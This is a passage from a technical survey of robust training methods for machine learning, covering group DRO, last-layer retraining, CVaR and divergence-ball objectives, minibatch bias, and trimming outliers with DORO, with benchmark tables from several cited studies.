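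Their method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network by ERM, discards its last layer, and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset with groups of equal size. They took that dataset from the validation set because reusing training data gave worse results. The method needs no group labels on the training set and has only one setting to tune, the strength of the regression's penalty. They also cite later work by Izmailov and others, which found ERM's features highly competitive with group DRO's. If so, group DRO's advantage on such problems comes mainly from how its last layer weights the features.

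Retraining the last layer has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues combined images of digits with images of cars and trucks, and made the digit predict the label perfectly in training. In this extreme case, they could not recover the vehicle features with high accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

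### Inferring the groups

*Just Train Twice*, by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), uses a first model's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. It trains an ERM model briefly, so that the model learns the shortcut without memorizing the exceptions. It then collects the training examples that this model misclassifies, repeats each one several times in the data, and trains a second model by ERM. On Waterbirds, the misclassified set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. When Liu and colleagues swapped each misclassified image for another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the method evidently relies on the mix of groups rather than the particular images.

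Another approach uses a small set of examples with group labels to predict the missing group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes one such method, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which trains a model to predict groups and then runs group DRO with the predicted groups. The table gives the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled for these methods.

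| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | validation set: tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set: tuning and fitting the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| SSA | validation set: tuning and predicting groups | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
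| Group DRO | training set and validation set | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Liu and colleagues calculated that *Just Train Twice* closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, averaged over the four datasets, but that figure depends on a weak ERM baseline. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, *Just Train Twice* averaged 74.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 73.5% for well-tuned ERM and 76.2% for class reweighting. SSA's result on MultiNLI is better evidence for the DRO objective. With predicted groups, SSA scores only 1.1 points below group DRO with true groups, and it beats every method in the table that has no worst-case objective.

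### Results on a wider range of datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Change is Hard*, with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They trained over 10,000 models, trying 16 random combinations of settings for each method. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on eight datasets when group labels were available in training. They chose the models by accuracy on the test set, so the numbers are upper estimates for every method.

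| Dataset | ERM | Group reweighting | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 78.6 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 72.5 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 76.0 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.9 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 50.2 | 75.7 | 71.7 | 74.5 |
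| NICO++ (60 kinds of object) | 37.6 | 41.9 | 23.7 | 37.8 |

Group DRO has the highest worst-group accuracy of all 20 methods on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR. It is within about a point of reweighting on CelebA, MetaShift and CheXpert, and clearly behind it on Waterbirds and NICO++. The Waterbirds result may understate how well group DRO can do, because the hyperparameter search for image networks did not include the ℓ2 penalty, and group DRO had needed a strong one. The search covered only the learning rate, the batch size and the step size for group weights. However, reweighting also depends on regularization, and it reached 86.9% on Waterbirds without a search over the ℓ2 penalty.

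MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR are the only two datasets for which Yang and colleagues list attribute imbalance as the sole problem, meaning that some attributes are much rarer than others but only weakly related to the label. In a separate experiment without group labels, they found that rebalancing the last layer helps against spurious correlations and rare classes but not against attribute imbalance. Rebalancing the data used to train the features gave a modest gain against attribute imbalance. This would explain why last-layer retraining does no better than ERM on MIMIC-CXR, while group DRO, which trains the whole network, does better. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' explanation of group DRO's lead on MultiNLI.

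All the methods can fail on the same dataset. Yang and colleagues also built a pneumonia dataset of X-rays from two hospitals, in which the hospital predicts the diagnosis. ERM had an average accuracy of 98.3% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 19.3%, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points across three runs, and the best of the 20 methods reached only 27.8%.

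### How the choice of model affects the ranking

Training with different settings and stopping times produces many candidate models to choose from. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, choosing by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the worst-group accuracy of *Just Train Twice* from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues measured average drops of 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. These drops are larger than most differences between the methods, so a comparison that tunes one method by worst-group accuracy and another by average accuracy is weak evidence about their objectives.

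Avoiding the loss does not take many labels. *Just Train Twice* kept its accuracy on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the labeled validation set to 119 images, though it fell to 76.0% when they halved that number. When no group labels are available, Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Averaged over their datasets, worst-group accuracy was 2.4 points lower with this rule than when choosing on the test set. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 10.2 points on average and by 30.9 on CheXpert. Worst-class accuracy is unreliable when a group's poor accuracy does not show up in the accuracy of its class, and on CelebA choosing by it lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.0 points.

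### Groups that miss the relevant attribute

If the designer of a Waterbirds classifier doesn't know that backgrounds matter and defines the groups by bird type alone, group DRO would do little to correct a model that misclassifies every waterbird on land. The training set has 1,113 waterbirds, 1,057 of them on water, so a model that gets those 1,057 right and the 56 on land wrong is still 95% accurate on waterbirds.

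Yang and colleagues measured this effect by withholding the attribute labels, so that group DRO treated each class as a group. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.0% to 78.5% when only the validation set had attribute labels, and to 68.3% when neither the training nor the validation set had them. Reweighting's accuracy fell by similar amounts, from 89.7% to 81.5% and 69.6%. On MultiNLI, group DRO without attribute labels reached 64.1%, slightly worse than ERM. Part of each drop comes from a change in how they selected models, but on CelebA, knowing the relevant attribute clearly mattered far more than choosing between group DRO and reweighting.

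In the same setting without labels, last-layer retraining still reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, probably because it fits the last layer on the validation set, and someone who knew about the shortcut had already balanced that set. Liu and colleagues therefore leave open whether methods like theirs can work when nobody has identified the spurious correlation.

Groups can also be too coarse. The standard test on CivilComments uses 16 overlapping groups, such as toxic comments that mention women. Group DRO can't handle overlapping groups directly, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four groups, defined only by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of eight identities. Its worst-group accuracy over the 16 groups was 69.9%, and they note that balancing the two classes does about as well.

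Even when the groups are right, the data within them may change between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the make-up of the minority groups, for example which bird species they contained. Most existing methods lost noticeable worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and one that had led slightly on the original CelebA test dropped by about 34.7%. The paper proposes taking the worst case over shifts within each group as well as over the mixture of groups.

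### When one group's gain is another's loss

Group DRO minimizes only the worst group's loss, so it ranks a model with losses of 0.50 and 0.50 on two groups above one with losses of 0.51 and 0.10, even though the second model's loss is only 0.01 higher on one group and 0.40 lower on the other. This trade-off may never arise for a network that can fit every group, but it can for a strongly regularized one.

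The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows that group DRO can lower accuracy on the majority groups while correcting minority examples, depending on the data. On one version of a synthetic dataset called Squares, a model misclassified nearly all the minority examples. Group DRO corrected about half of them, but accuracy on the majority groups fell. On another version, it corrected many minority examples while accuracy on the majority groups stayed high.

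Worst-group accuracy can also improve while other metrics get worse. On CheXpert, group DRO raised it from ERM's 50.2% to 74.5%, but average accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.9%. Worst-class precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct for the class where that share is lowest, fell from 37.6% to 28.3%. Yang and colleagues found this negative relationship between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision across models on several datasets, and they consider it alarming for medical diagnosis. A hospital would have to weigh missed cases in the worst group against additional false alarms elsewhere.

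### Recent comparisons and large pretrained models

Better pretraining can narrow the gap without changing the objective. In Yang and colleagues' tests of an image transformer on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images to 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion. *Just Train Twice* reached 81.2% with the larger set, so it no longer helped. On CheXpert, the same change in pretraining raised ERM's accuracy only from 40.4% to 48.7%, while last-layer retraining reached 72.5%. The gain was presumably smaller because a network learns less about X-rays than about birds from general photographs.

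The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 give no single ranking. In the *Reproducibility study*, group DRO usually beat last-layer retraining but needed more compute. It generally improved results less than RR-ClArC and CFKD, two methods that correct a model using explanations of its predictions. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested income prediction on census data in which the smallest group made up about 1% of the examples. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for DRO without groups, 56% for group DRO, and 61% for the paper's variant, which also allows for uncertainty about each group's distribution. Group DRO and the variant both gained a lot over ERM, but the comparison included no balancing method, so the results don't show whether the objective produced those gains.

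Current work concentrates on reducing the need for group labels. *ProME* (2026) tries to improve worst-group accuracy without group labels on the training set, and sorts competing methods by the labels they use so that readers can compare those with the same information. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts large models pretrained on tables of data. Across five benchmarks, its robust method averaged 72.6% worst-group accuracy with estimated groups and 73.7% with true groups, compared with 71.8% for group DRO with true groups. True labels therefore raised that method's accuracy by about one point, far less than on CelebA, where the alternative was to ignore the attribute altogether.

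The evidence for the worst-case objective is clearest on MultiNLI, where three research groups independently found a large advantage over balancing or upweighting. On the standard image benchmarks, a designer who already has group labels can expect subsampling or last-layer retraining to give similar results with much less compute.

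## Training on the worst examples when groups are unknown

Group labels are often unavailable. Users of a speech recognizer rarely report their accents, and its designers may not know which accents it handles badly. CVaR doesn't require labels, because its cap on weights allows all the weight to go to any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. If every group is that large, CVaR is an upper bound on every group's average loss, and training can lower this bound.

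### A ceiling on every group's loss

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recordings come from speakers with a regional accent, and a speech recognizer has a loss of 1.5 on each of them. Another 30 recordings are so noisy that the loss is 3, and on the remaining 920 it is 0.1. The average loss is 0.26. At α = 0.05, the tail holds 50 recordings, made up of the 30 noisy ones and 20 of the accented ones. CVaR is therefore (30 · 3 + 20 · 1.5)/50 = 2.4, which is above the accented group's average loss of 1.5. If training lowers CVaR to 1, the group's average loss can't be above 1 either. But most of the recordings in the tail are noisy ones, so most of the training effort goes to them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) proved a similar bound for a chi-square ball in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, and noted that it is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than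 within them.

The ceiling holds only for the data used to compute the CVaR. A network that memorizes its training set has a training CVaR near zero and can still fail on new examples from a small group, just as it can under group DRO.

### Three ways to weight examples by loss

CVaR limits how much the weight of any single example can grow. The chi-square and KL (Kullback–Leibler) balls limit the reweighting as a whole. Let r be an example's weight under Q divided by its original weight. The two balls contain every Q for which

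- chi-square: ½ E[(r − 1)²] ≤ ρ
- KL: E[r log r] ≤ ρ

where the expected values are over the training distribution, and ρ is the radius of the ball. Like CVaR, the worst case over each ball has a dual form, a minimum over one extra number. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the one for chi-square, and the one for KL follows from their general formula:

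- chi-square: min over η of { η + √(1 + 2ρ) · √E[(L − η)₊²] }
- KL: min over τ > 0 of { τρ + τ log E[exp(L/τ)] }

The three objectives differ in how the worst-case distribution weights examples. CVaR gives equal weight to every example whose loss L is beyond a threshold and no weight to the rest. The chi-square ball gives examples with losses above η weights proportional to L − η, and gives the rest no weight. The KL ball produces an exponential tilt, with weights proportional to exp(L/τ), so every example keeps some weight but the largest losses can dominate.

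One can also fix τ instead of the radius. The term τρ is then constant, and the remaining term, τ log E[exp(L/τ)], is called a tilted loss. It approaches the average loss as τ grows and the maximum loss as τ shrinks to zero. One can also replace the chi-square limit with a penalty of λ times the divergence. Levy and colleagues show that if λ is at least as large as the range of the losses, the penalized objective is exactly the mean loss plus the variance divided by 2λ.

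The radius that matches α is the divergence of a group containing exactly a fraction α of the data. The group's distribution has r = 1/α on its members and r = 0 elsewhere, so its chi-square divergence is ½(1/α − 1) and its KL divergence is log(1/α), or 9.5 and 3.0 at α = 0.05. Larger groups have smaller divergences, so balls with these radii contain every group with a share of α or more. They also contain every other reweighting that CVaR permits, so their worst-case average losses are at least as high as CVaR. The table applies all three objectives to the ten losses from the first section, with α = 0.2.

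| Uncertainty set | Weight on the loss of 6 | On the loss of 2 | On the loss of 0.5 | On each loss of 0.1 | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.49 |
| KL, ρ = 1.61 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 5.26 |

Hashimoto and colleagues and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, recommend a larger chi-square radius, which is ½(1/α − 1)² in the convention used here. That radius also guarantees the ceiling when α is at most one half, but it is far more cautious than α suggests. At α = 0.05 the radius is 180.5, and the ball contains every group with at least 1/362 of the data, or 0.28%. For the ten losses at α = 0.2, the radius would be 8, enough to put all the weight on the single loss of 6.

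### Groups that shrink when a system serves them badly

A system that serves a group badly may lose that group's data as well. Hashimoto and colleagues modeled a service that retrains on its current users in every round. If a group has λ users in one round, its expected number in the next is

λ · ν(R) + b,

where R is the group's average loss, ν(R) is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as R rises, and b is the number of new users.

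In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, every user is a number, −1 in group A and 1 in group B. The model predicts a single number θ, and each user's loss is the squared distance to θ. A fraction e^(−R) of each group stays each round, where R is the group's loss. When the groups are equally large, ERM chooses θ = 0, and both have a loss of 1. If B is instead 1% larger and A 1% smaller, ERM chooses θ = 0.01, which lowers B's loss to about 0.98 and raises A's to about 1.02. More of B's users then stay, and B's surplus grows from 1% to about 1.1% by the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the balanced state is unstable, and the only other resting points are where the model predicts one group's number exactly. The other group then has a loss of 4, and fewer than 2% of its users stay each round.

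They also simulated a classification task in which both groups started with 1,000 users and similarly high accuracy. Random fluctuations were enough to make the groups unequal, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from one of them.

CVaR removes the instability in the example with two numbers if α is at most the smaller group's share. If θ is above 0, the worst α fraction of users all belong to A, and if it is below 0, they all belong to B, so CVaR is lowest at θ = 0, whichever group is larger. Both groups then keep the same fraction of their users, and since equal numbers of new users join each group, the groups gradually return to equal size. Hashimoto and colleagues used a chi-square ball for the same purpose. In their test on text autocomplete with crowdworkers, minority users were more satisfied than under ERM, and the disparity grew less over time.

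### What a small batch does to the tail

Neural networks train on small batches of examples. The most direct way to train on CVaR with a batch of n examples is to repeat four steps:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Sort the losses and find the threshold that separates the αn largest from the rest.
3. Give each example above the threshold a weight of 1/(αn), give the example at the threshold whatever weight is left, and give the others none.
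4. Take a gradient step on the weighted average loss.

For a chi-square or KL objective, the ramp or the tilt replaces the cut-off in steps 2 and 3.

With a batch of 64 and α = 0.05, αn is 3.2. Three examples have a weight of 0.3125 each, a fourth has 0.0625, and the remaining 60 contribute nothing to the gradient. The gradient is about as noisy as an ordinary one computed from three examples. If one instead trains η as a parameter alongside θ, the number of examples above η varies from batch to batch, and about 4% of batches contain none.

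Estimates of CVaR from small batches are also too low on average. Suppose 5% of all examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, so that CVaR at α = 0.05 is 1. The worst 5% of a batch of 64 is 3.2 examples. If the batch contains only two of the bad examples, the rest of that tail has zero loss, and the batch's CVaR is 2/3.2, or about 0.63. If it contains six, its CVaR is 1. Because extra bad examples can't raise the estimate above 1 to offset the batches with too few, the average estimate is 0.78 for batches of 64 and 0.40 for batches of 10.

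Training on such batches therefore minimizes a different objective, the average CVaR of a batch. Levy and colleagues proved that the gap between the two objectives is at most on the order of B/√(αn), where B is the largest possible loss. All-or-nothing losses like those in the example show that this bound cannot be improved in general. When losses are spread smoothly, the gap shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

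### Larger batches and multilevel estimates

The obvious remedy is a larger batch. Levy and colleagues also analyzed multilevel Monte Carlo, which mimics a large batch but usually needs fewer examples. It computes the gradient on a small batch of n₀ examples and adds a random correction. For the correction, it picks a level J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼ and so on up to a maximum, and draws 2^J · n₀ examples. It then subtracts the average of the gradients on the two halves of this batch from the gradient on the whole batch. The difference estimates how much doubling the batch changes the gradient. Dividing it by the probability of the chosen level makes the corrections add up, on average, to the gradient of the largest batch. With n₀ = 10 and a largest batch of 5,120, the method needs 100 examples per step on average.

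For convex losses, this method needs on the order of 1/(αε²) gradient evaluations to get within ε of the lowest CVaR, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound for training η as a parameter is on the order of 1/(α²ε²), which is 20 times as large at α = 0.05 if the constants are equal. The 1/(αε²) bound does not depend on the size of the dataset, and Levy and colleagues proved that no method based on sampled gradients can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

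The simpler remedy worked better in their experiments. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet and a set of 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. Batches of 50 to 5,000 examples came within 2% of the best objective value with 9 to 16 times less computation than full-batch training on the digits, and 27 to 36 times less on ImageNet. The bias was small for nearly every batch size above 10. The multilevel method avoided the bias, but its corrections were so noisy that it never came within 2% of the optimum in the timings they report.

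On the digits, DRO lowered the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with well-tuned ERM, though accuracy on that subgroup rose only slightly. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, the loss fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point. These results are encouraging for training without group labels, but the experiments trained only the last layer.

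### Drawing hard examples more often

Curi and colleagues tackled the shortage of tail examples by changing how training draws its batches. Their sampler keeps a weight w for each of the N training examples, with all weights equal to 1 at the start. In the efficient version, it draws an example with probability

q = (1/k) · cw/(1 + cw),

where k is αN, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction cw/(1 + cw) stays below 1 however large w becomes, so q never exceeds 1/k, which is exactly CVaR's cap of 1/α times the original weight. After each draw, the model takes an ordinary gradient step on the example, and the sampler multiplies the example's weight by exp(η_s · ℓ/q), where ℓ is its loss and η_s a step size. Dividing by q makes up for examples that it seldom draws.

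Training therefore starts as ERM and gradually concentrates on the tail. Every example in a batch contributes to the gradient, and no gradient has to be multiplied by 1/α. But the guarantee is weaker than that of Levy and colleagues, because the number of steps needed grows with the size of the dataset.

Curi and colleagues compared the sampler with ERM, with the standard method of training η as a parameter, and with a smoothed version of the standard method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the test results were as follows:

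| Method | Accuracy | Average loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94% | 0.24 | 2.49 |
| Adaptive sampling | 94% | 0.25 | 2.36 |
| Standard CVaR training | 59% | 1.32 | 2.02 |
| Smoothed CVaR training | 86% | 0.32 | 2.79 |

Standard CVaR training achieved the lowest CVaR and by far the worst accuracy. Curi and colleagues explain that the resulting model's predictions were close to uniform. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right label, so confident errors produce very large losses. A model can avoid them by spreading probability across the classes. If it gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, its loss would be log 10 = 2.30 on every image, so its CVaR would also be 2.30. That is lower than the CVaR of ERM or adaptive sampling, although the model would have learned nothing. A low CVaR is therefore little evidence that a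 model is useful unless its accuracy is also checked.

Adaptive sampling has a clearer advantage on some smaller datasets, where Curi and colleagues fitted linear classifiers. On Adult, an income-prediction dataset, adaptive sampling and ERM both had an accuracy of 85%, but adaptive sampling had a CVaR of 1.95, compared with 3.13 for ERM. On Spambase, a set of emails, adaptive sampling had a lower CVaR than ERM (1.04 compared with 5.23) but also a lower accuracy (90% compared with 92%).

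They also tested a form of group failure by making the majority class in each dataset the minority in training and leaving the test set unchanged. Adaptive sampling then averaged 65% accuracy on Adult, compared with 60% for ERM, and 84% on Splice, a set of gene sequences, compared with 50% for ERM. Upsampling the rare class and training with ERM did about as well, and combining upsampling with adaptive sampling did best. As with group DRO, simple balancing provides much of the benefit if you know what to balance.

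In a similar test on CIFAR-10, with some classes much rarer than others, adaptive sampling beat ERM clearly with a VGG16 network but only slightly with a ResNet-18. Curi and colleagues suggest that a network able to fit every example brings both the average loss and CVaR to zero, so optimizing CVaR instead of the average loss makes little difference.

### When DRO selects the same classifier as ERM

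CVaR's upper bound on group losses can be too loose to protect a group. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. If a classifier's error rate is e, its CVaR is e/α when e is below α, and 1 otherwise. The classifier with the lowest error rate, which ERM would select, therefore also has the lowest CVaR.

For example, suppose one group makes up 5% of the data. Classifier A is wrong on 4% of all examples, all of them in that group, so its error rate there is 80%. Classifier B is wrong on 4.5% of the examples in every group. At α = 0.05, A has a CVaR of 0.8 and B has a CVaR of 0.9. Minimizing CVaR therefore selects A, as does ERM, although A's worst-group error is almost 18 times B's.

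The same happens with chi-square and KL balls if the objective counts errors rather than measuring confidence, the uncertainty set limits only how far the weights of individual examples can move, and the worst-case error rate is below 100%. Only the number of errors then matters, not which examples they fall on. If the worst-case rate reaches 100% for several classifiers, they all have the same objective value. Group DRO avoids this problem because its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of groups, so it would choose B.

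Hu and others raised this problem in 2018. Levy and colleagues cite that paper among several that call for extra constraints on the uncertainty set, and *DORO* notes that DRO did worse than ERM in Hu and others' experiments. In practice, training uses a continuous loss, so DRO and ERM can lead to different classifiers. But Levy and colleagues found that the benefits of DRO showed up mainly in continuous measures and much less in accuracy, as one would expect from the argument.

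### Decisions that depend on one observation

CVaR is most attractive when a few losses are far larger than the rest, but those are also the conditions in which a sample says least about the tail. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, studied losses so heavy-tailed that their variance may be infinite. They assume only that E[L^(1+κ)] is finite for some κ between 0 and 1. The model with the lowest CVaR on n examples can then have a true CVaR above the best possible by an amount on the order of

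(1/α) · (1/n)^(κ/(1+κ)),

apart from logarithmic factors and the complexity of the model class. With κ = 1, halving this error takes four times as much data. With κ = 0.5, it takes eight times as much. They proved that no other method can achieve a faster rate without stronger assumptions.

The choice between models can also depend on a single observation. Mulumudi and colleagues constructed two models, one with a strictly lower true CVaR. With probability at least c · n^(−κ)/(log n)², where c is a constant, the sample is one where adding or removing a single observation changes which model has the lower measured CVaR. At κ = 0.5, a hundred times as much data reduces this bound by only a factor of about ten, ignoring the logarithm. This is a worst case because they choose the models' losses separately for each sample size. They present this instability as a weakness ERM does not share, but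 one extreme loss can also dominate an ordinary average when the variance is infinite. CVaR makes this worse by multiplying the weight of each tail example by 1/α.

The threshold is another source of instability. If few losses lie near VaR, a tiny change in the distribution can move VaR far, and examples then enter or leave the tail together. In the ten-loss example, no loss lies between 0.5 and 2, so a slight change in the weights can move VaR at α = 0.2 between those values.

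Mulumudi and colleagues show that capping extreme losses, at a level that rises with the sample size, limits the influence of single observations without slowing the rate. They also propose a version that tolerates corrupted data by taking the median of estimates from separate blocks of the sample, but they acknowledge that it is not directly practical for models with many parameters. A cap is easy to apply, but it reduces the influence of the largest losses, which may be the ones the designer chose CVaR to address.

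## Mislabeled and inherently hard examples in the tail

Whether to cap or discard the largest losses depends on what causes them. An example can have a high loss because training gave too little weight to similar examples, because its label is wrong, or because nobody could have predicted the outcome from the available information. DRO gives extra weight to all three kinds of example, but only the first kind should get it.

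### Why an example has a high loss

A photograph of a waterbird on land has a high loss if the model relies on the background. DRO is meant for cases like this, where more training on such photographs can teach the model to rely on the bird instead.

If an annotator has labeled a photograph of a landbird as a waterbird, training on it makes the model worse. The loss on that photograph also grows as the model gets better at telling landbirds from waterbirds. The loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69 when the model assigns each label a probability of 0.5, and −log 0.01 = 4.6 when it correctly assigns "landbird" a probability of 0.99.

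An unpredictable outcome has a high loss even when the label is right. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the data, and 10 of them later reoffend. ERM predicts a 10% chance for each. The loss is then 2.30 on each of the ten who reoffend and 0.11 on each of the other 90, for an average of 0.33. This average is irreducible, because no model with the same inputs can achieve a lower one.

Suppose 10 of 100 people with identical features reoffend. Minimizing the average log loss gives each person a 10% predicted chance of reoffending, while minimizing CVaR at α = 0.05, the average of the worst five losses, gives 50%. Below 50%, the worst five losses all belong to people who reoffended, so raising the prediction lowers CVaR. Above 50%, the people who did not reoffend have the higher losses, so raising it further increases CVaR. Predicting 50% instead of 10% lowers CVaR from 2.30 to 0.69 but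 overstates the risk fivefold. Similarly, in group DRO, a group with unpredictable outcomes can remain the worst group indefinitely and take weight from groups that the model could still improve on. Subtracting the irreducible loss first would avoid both problems, but that loss is rarely known.

### How a few wrong labels can fill the tail

If 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong and those 100 examples have the highest losses, they make up a fifth of the 500 examples in the tail at α = 0.05. At α = 0.01, they fill the whole tail. Under ERM, the same examples have 1% of the weight. In general, a fraction ε of wrong labels can make up ε/α of the tail, or all of it when ε ≥ α.

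This is the worst case, since some mislabeled examples will have moderate losses. But even a low error rate can produce about as many mislabeled examples as there are examples in a small group. In Waterbirds, a 1% error rate would mislabel 48 training images, almost as many as the 56 that show waterbirds on land.

### Removing and adding outliers

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested how much such examples matter on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained a small network on 5,049 people by ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO. Under both forms of DRO, test accuracy was lower than under ERM, both on average and in the worst of four groups (white, other races, male and female). Both measures also jumped up and down during training. The training and test losses fell steadily, so failure to optimize the objective doesn't explain the jumps.

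They then trained a network by ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and started again with a new network. After five rounds, they had removed 1,000 examples. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this reduced dataset, both forms of DRO became unstable again and less accurate, while ERM barely changed.

The label flips are the stronger evidence, because the experimenters knew those labels were wrong. In the removal test, outliers are identified by their high loss, which is also what puts an example in DRO's tail. Removing the highest-loss fifth of the data therefore takes away much of what DRO would have concentrated on, whether or not anything is wrong with it. ERM's test accuracy on COMPAS is only about 69%, so many of the 1,000 removed examples probably described people whose behavior the inputs could not predict,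 and some may have belonged to a neglected group. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may keep some outliers and discard some valid examples.

### Trimming the losses before taking the tail

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), assumes that a fraction ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. The CVaR version repeats four steps:

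1. Compute the losses on a batch of n examples and sort them.
2. Set aside the εn examples with the highest losses, rounding the number down.
3. Compute CVaR at level α for the rest of the batch.
4. Take a gradient step to lower it.

For the ten losses from the first section, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.2, DORO sets aside the loss of 6. The worst 20% of the remaining nine is 1.8 examples, so the objective is (2 + 0.8 · 0.5)/1.8 = 1.33, compared with a CVaR of 4. The objective would still be 1.33 if the largest loss were 600. DORO therefore reintroduces the main defect of VaR, which ignores how large the losses are beyond a threshold. An example that DORO sets aside at one step can return later, when its loss is no longer among the highest.

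Statisticians study the same idea under the name interval CVaR, which is the average of the losses between two quantiles. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) cites a proof that estimates of this measure are robust to small changes in the data distribution only if the interval leaves out both ends of the loss distribution. Ordinary CVaR includes the upper end, so its estimates are not robust in this sense.

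Zhai and colleagues also proved a bound on the worst group's loss on clean data. It is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and

(3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where α is the smallest group's share and σ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this expression is about 6σ. But a group with 5% of the data can't have an average loss above σ/√0.05, or about 4.5σ, under any training method, so the guarantee adds nothing there. It is informative only when ε is below roughly α/9.

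### What trimming achieved

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, using 16 overlapping groups for each of the two larger datasets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first for the worst group and then on average.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 / 69.3 | 53.9 / 95.0 | 64.6 / 92.0 |
| CVaR | 68.2 / 68.5 | 66.4 / 82.8 | 63.9 / 89.1 |
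| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 / 69.4 | 72.2 / 92.9 | 68.0 / 90.5 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 / 67.9 | 67.8 / 83.9 | 65.6 / 90.1 |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.2 / 69.6 | 68.3 / 82.2 | 67.2 / 90.1 |

DORO helped most clearly on CelebA. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy by 12.2, while CVaR-DORO raised worst-group accuracy by 18.3 points and lowered average accuracy by only 2.1. On COMPAS, the DORO versions beat ERM by less than half a point, and on CivilComments the 95% confidence intervals for ERM, CVaR and CVaR-DORO all overlap. The paper concludes that DORO consistently improves both average and worst-group accuracy, but on CelebA chi-square DORO had lower average accuracy than chi-square DRO.

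Trimming also made accuracy more stable across epochs (passes through the data), but it still varied widely. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs was 0.7 points for ERM, 11.5 for CVaR and 4.0 for CVaR-DORO. For worst-group accuracy, it was 8.6, 21.5 and 16.8 points, respectively. The result therefore depends heavily on which epoch's model one keeps.

### Choosing α and ε

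In theory, α should be the smallest group's share of the data, and ε should be at least the share of outliers. On CelebA, the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data, but the best α was much larger. With ε = 0.01, worst-group accuracy peaked at α = 0.25 for both versions of DORO and fell at 0.3. At α = 0.25, no example's weight can grow more than fourfold, so the smallest group can have at most about 3.4% of the total weight. The bound on group losses does not apply to a group that small, so the theory does not explain this success.

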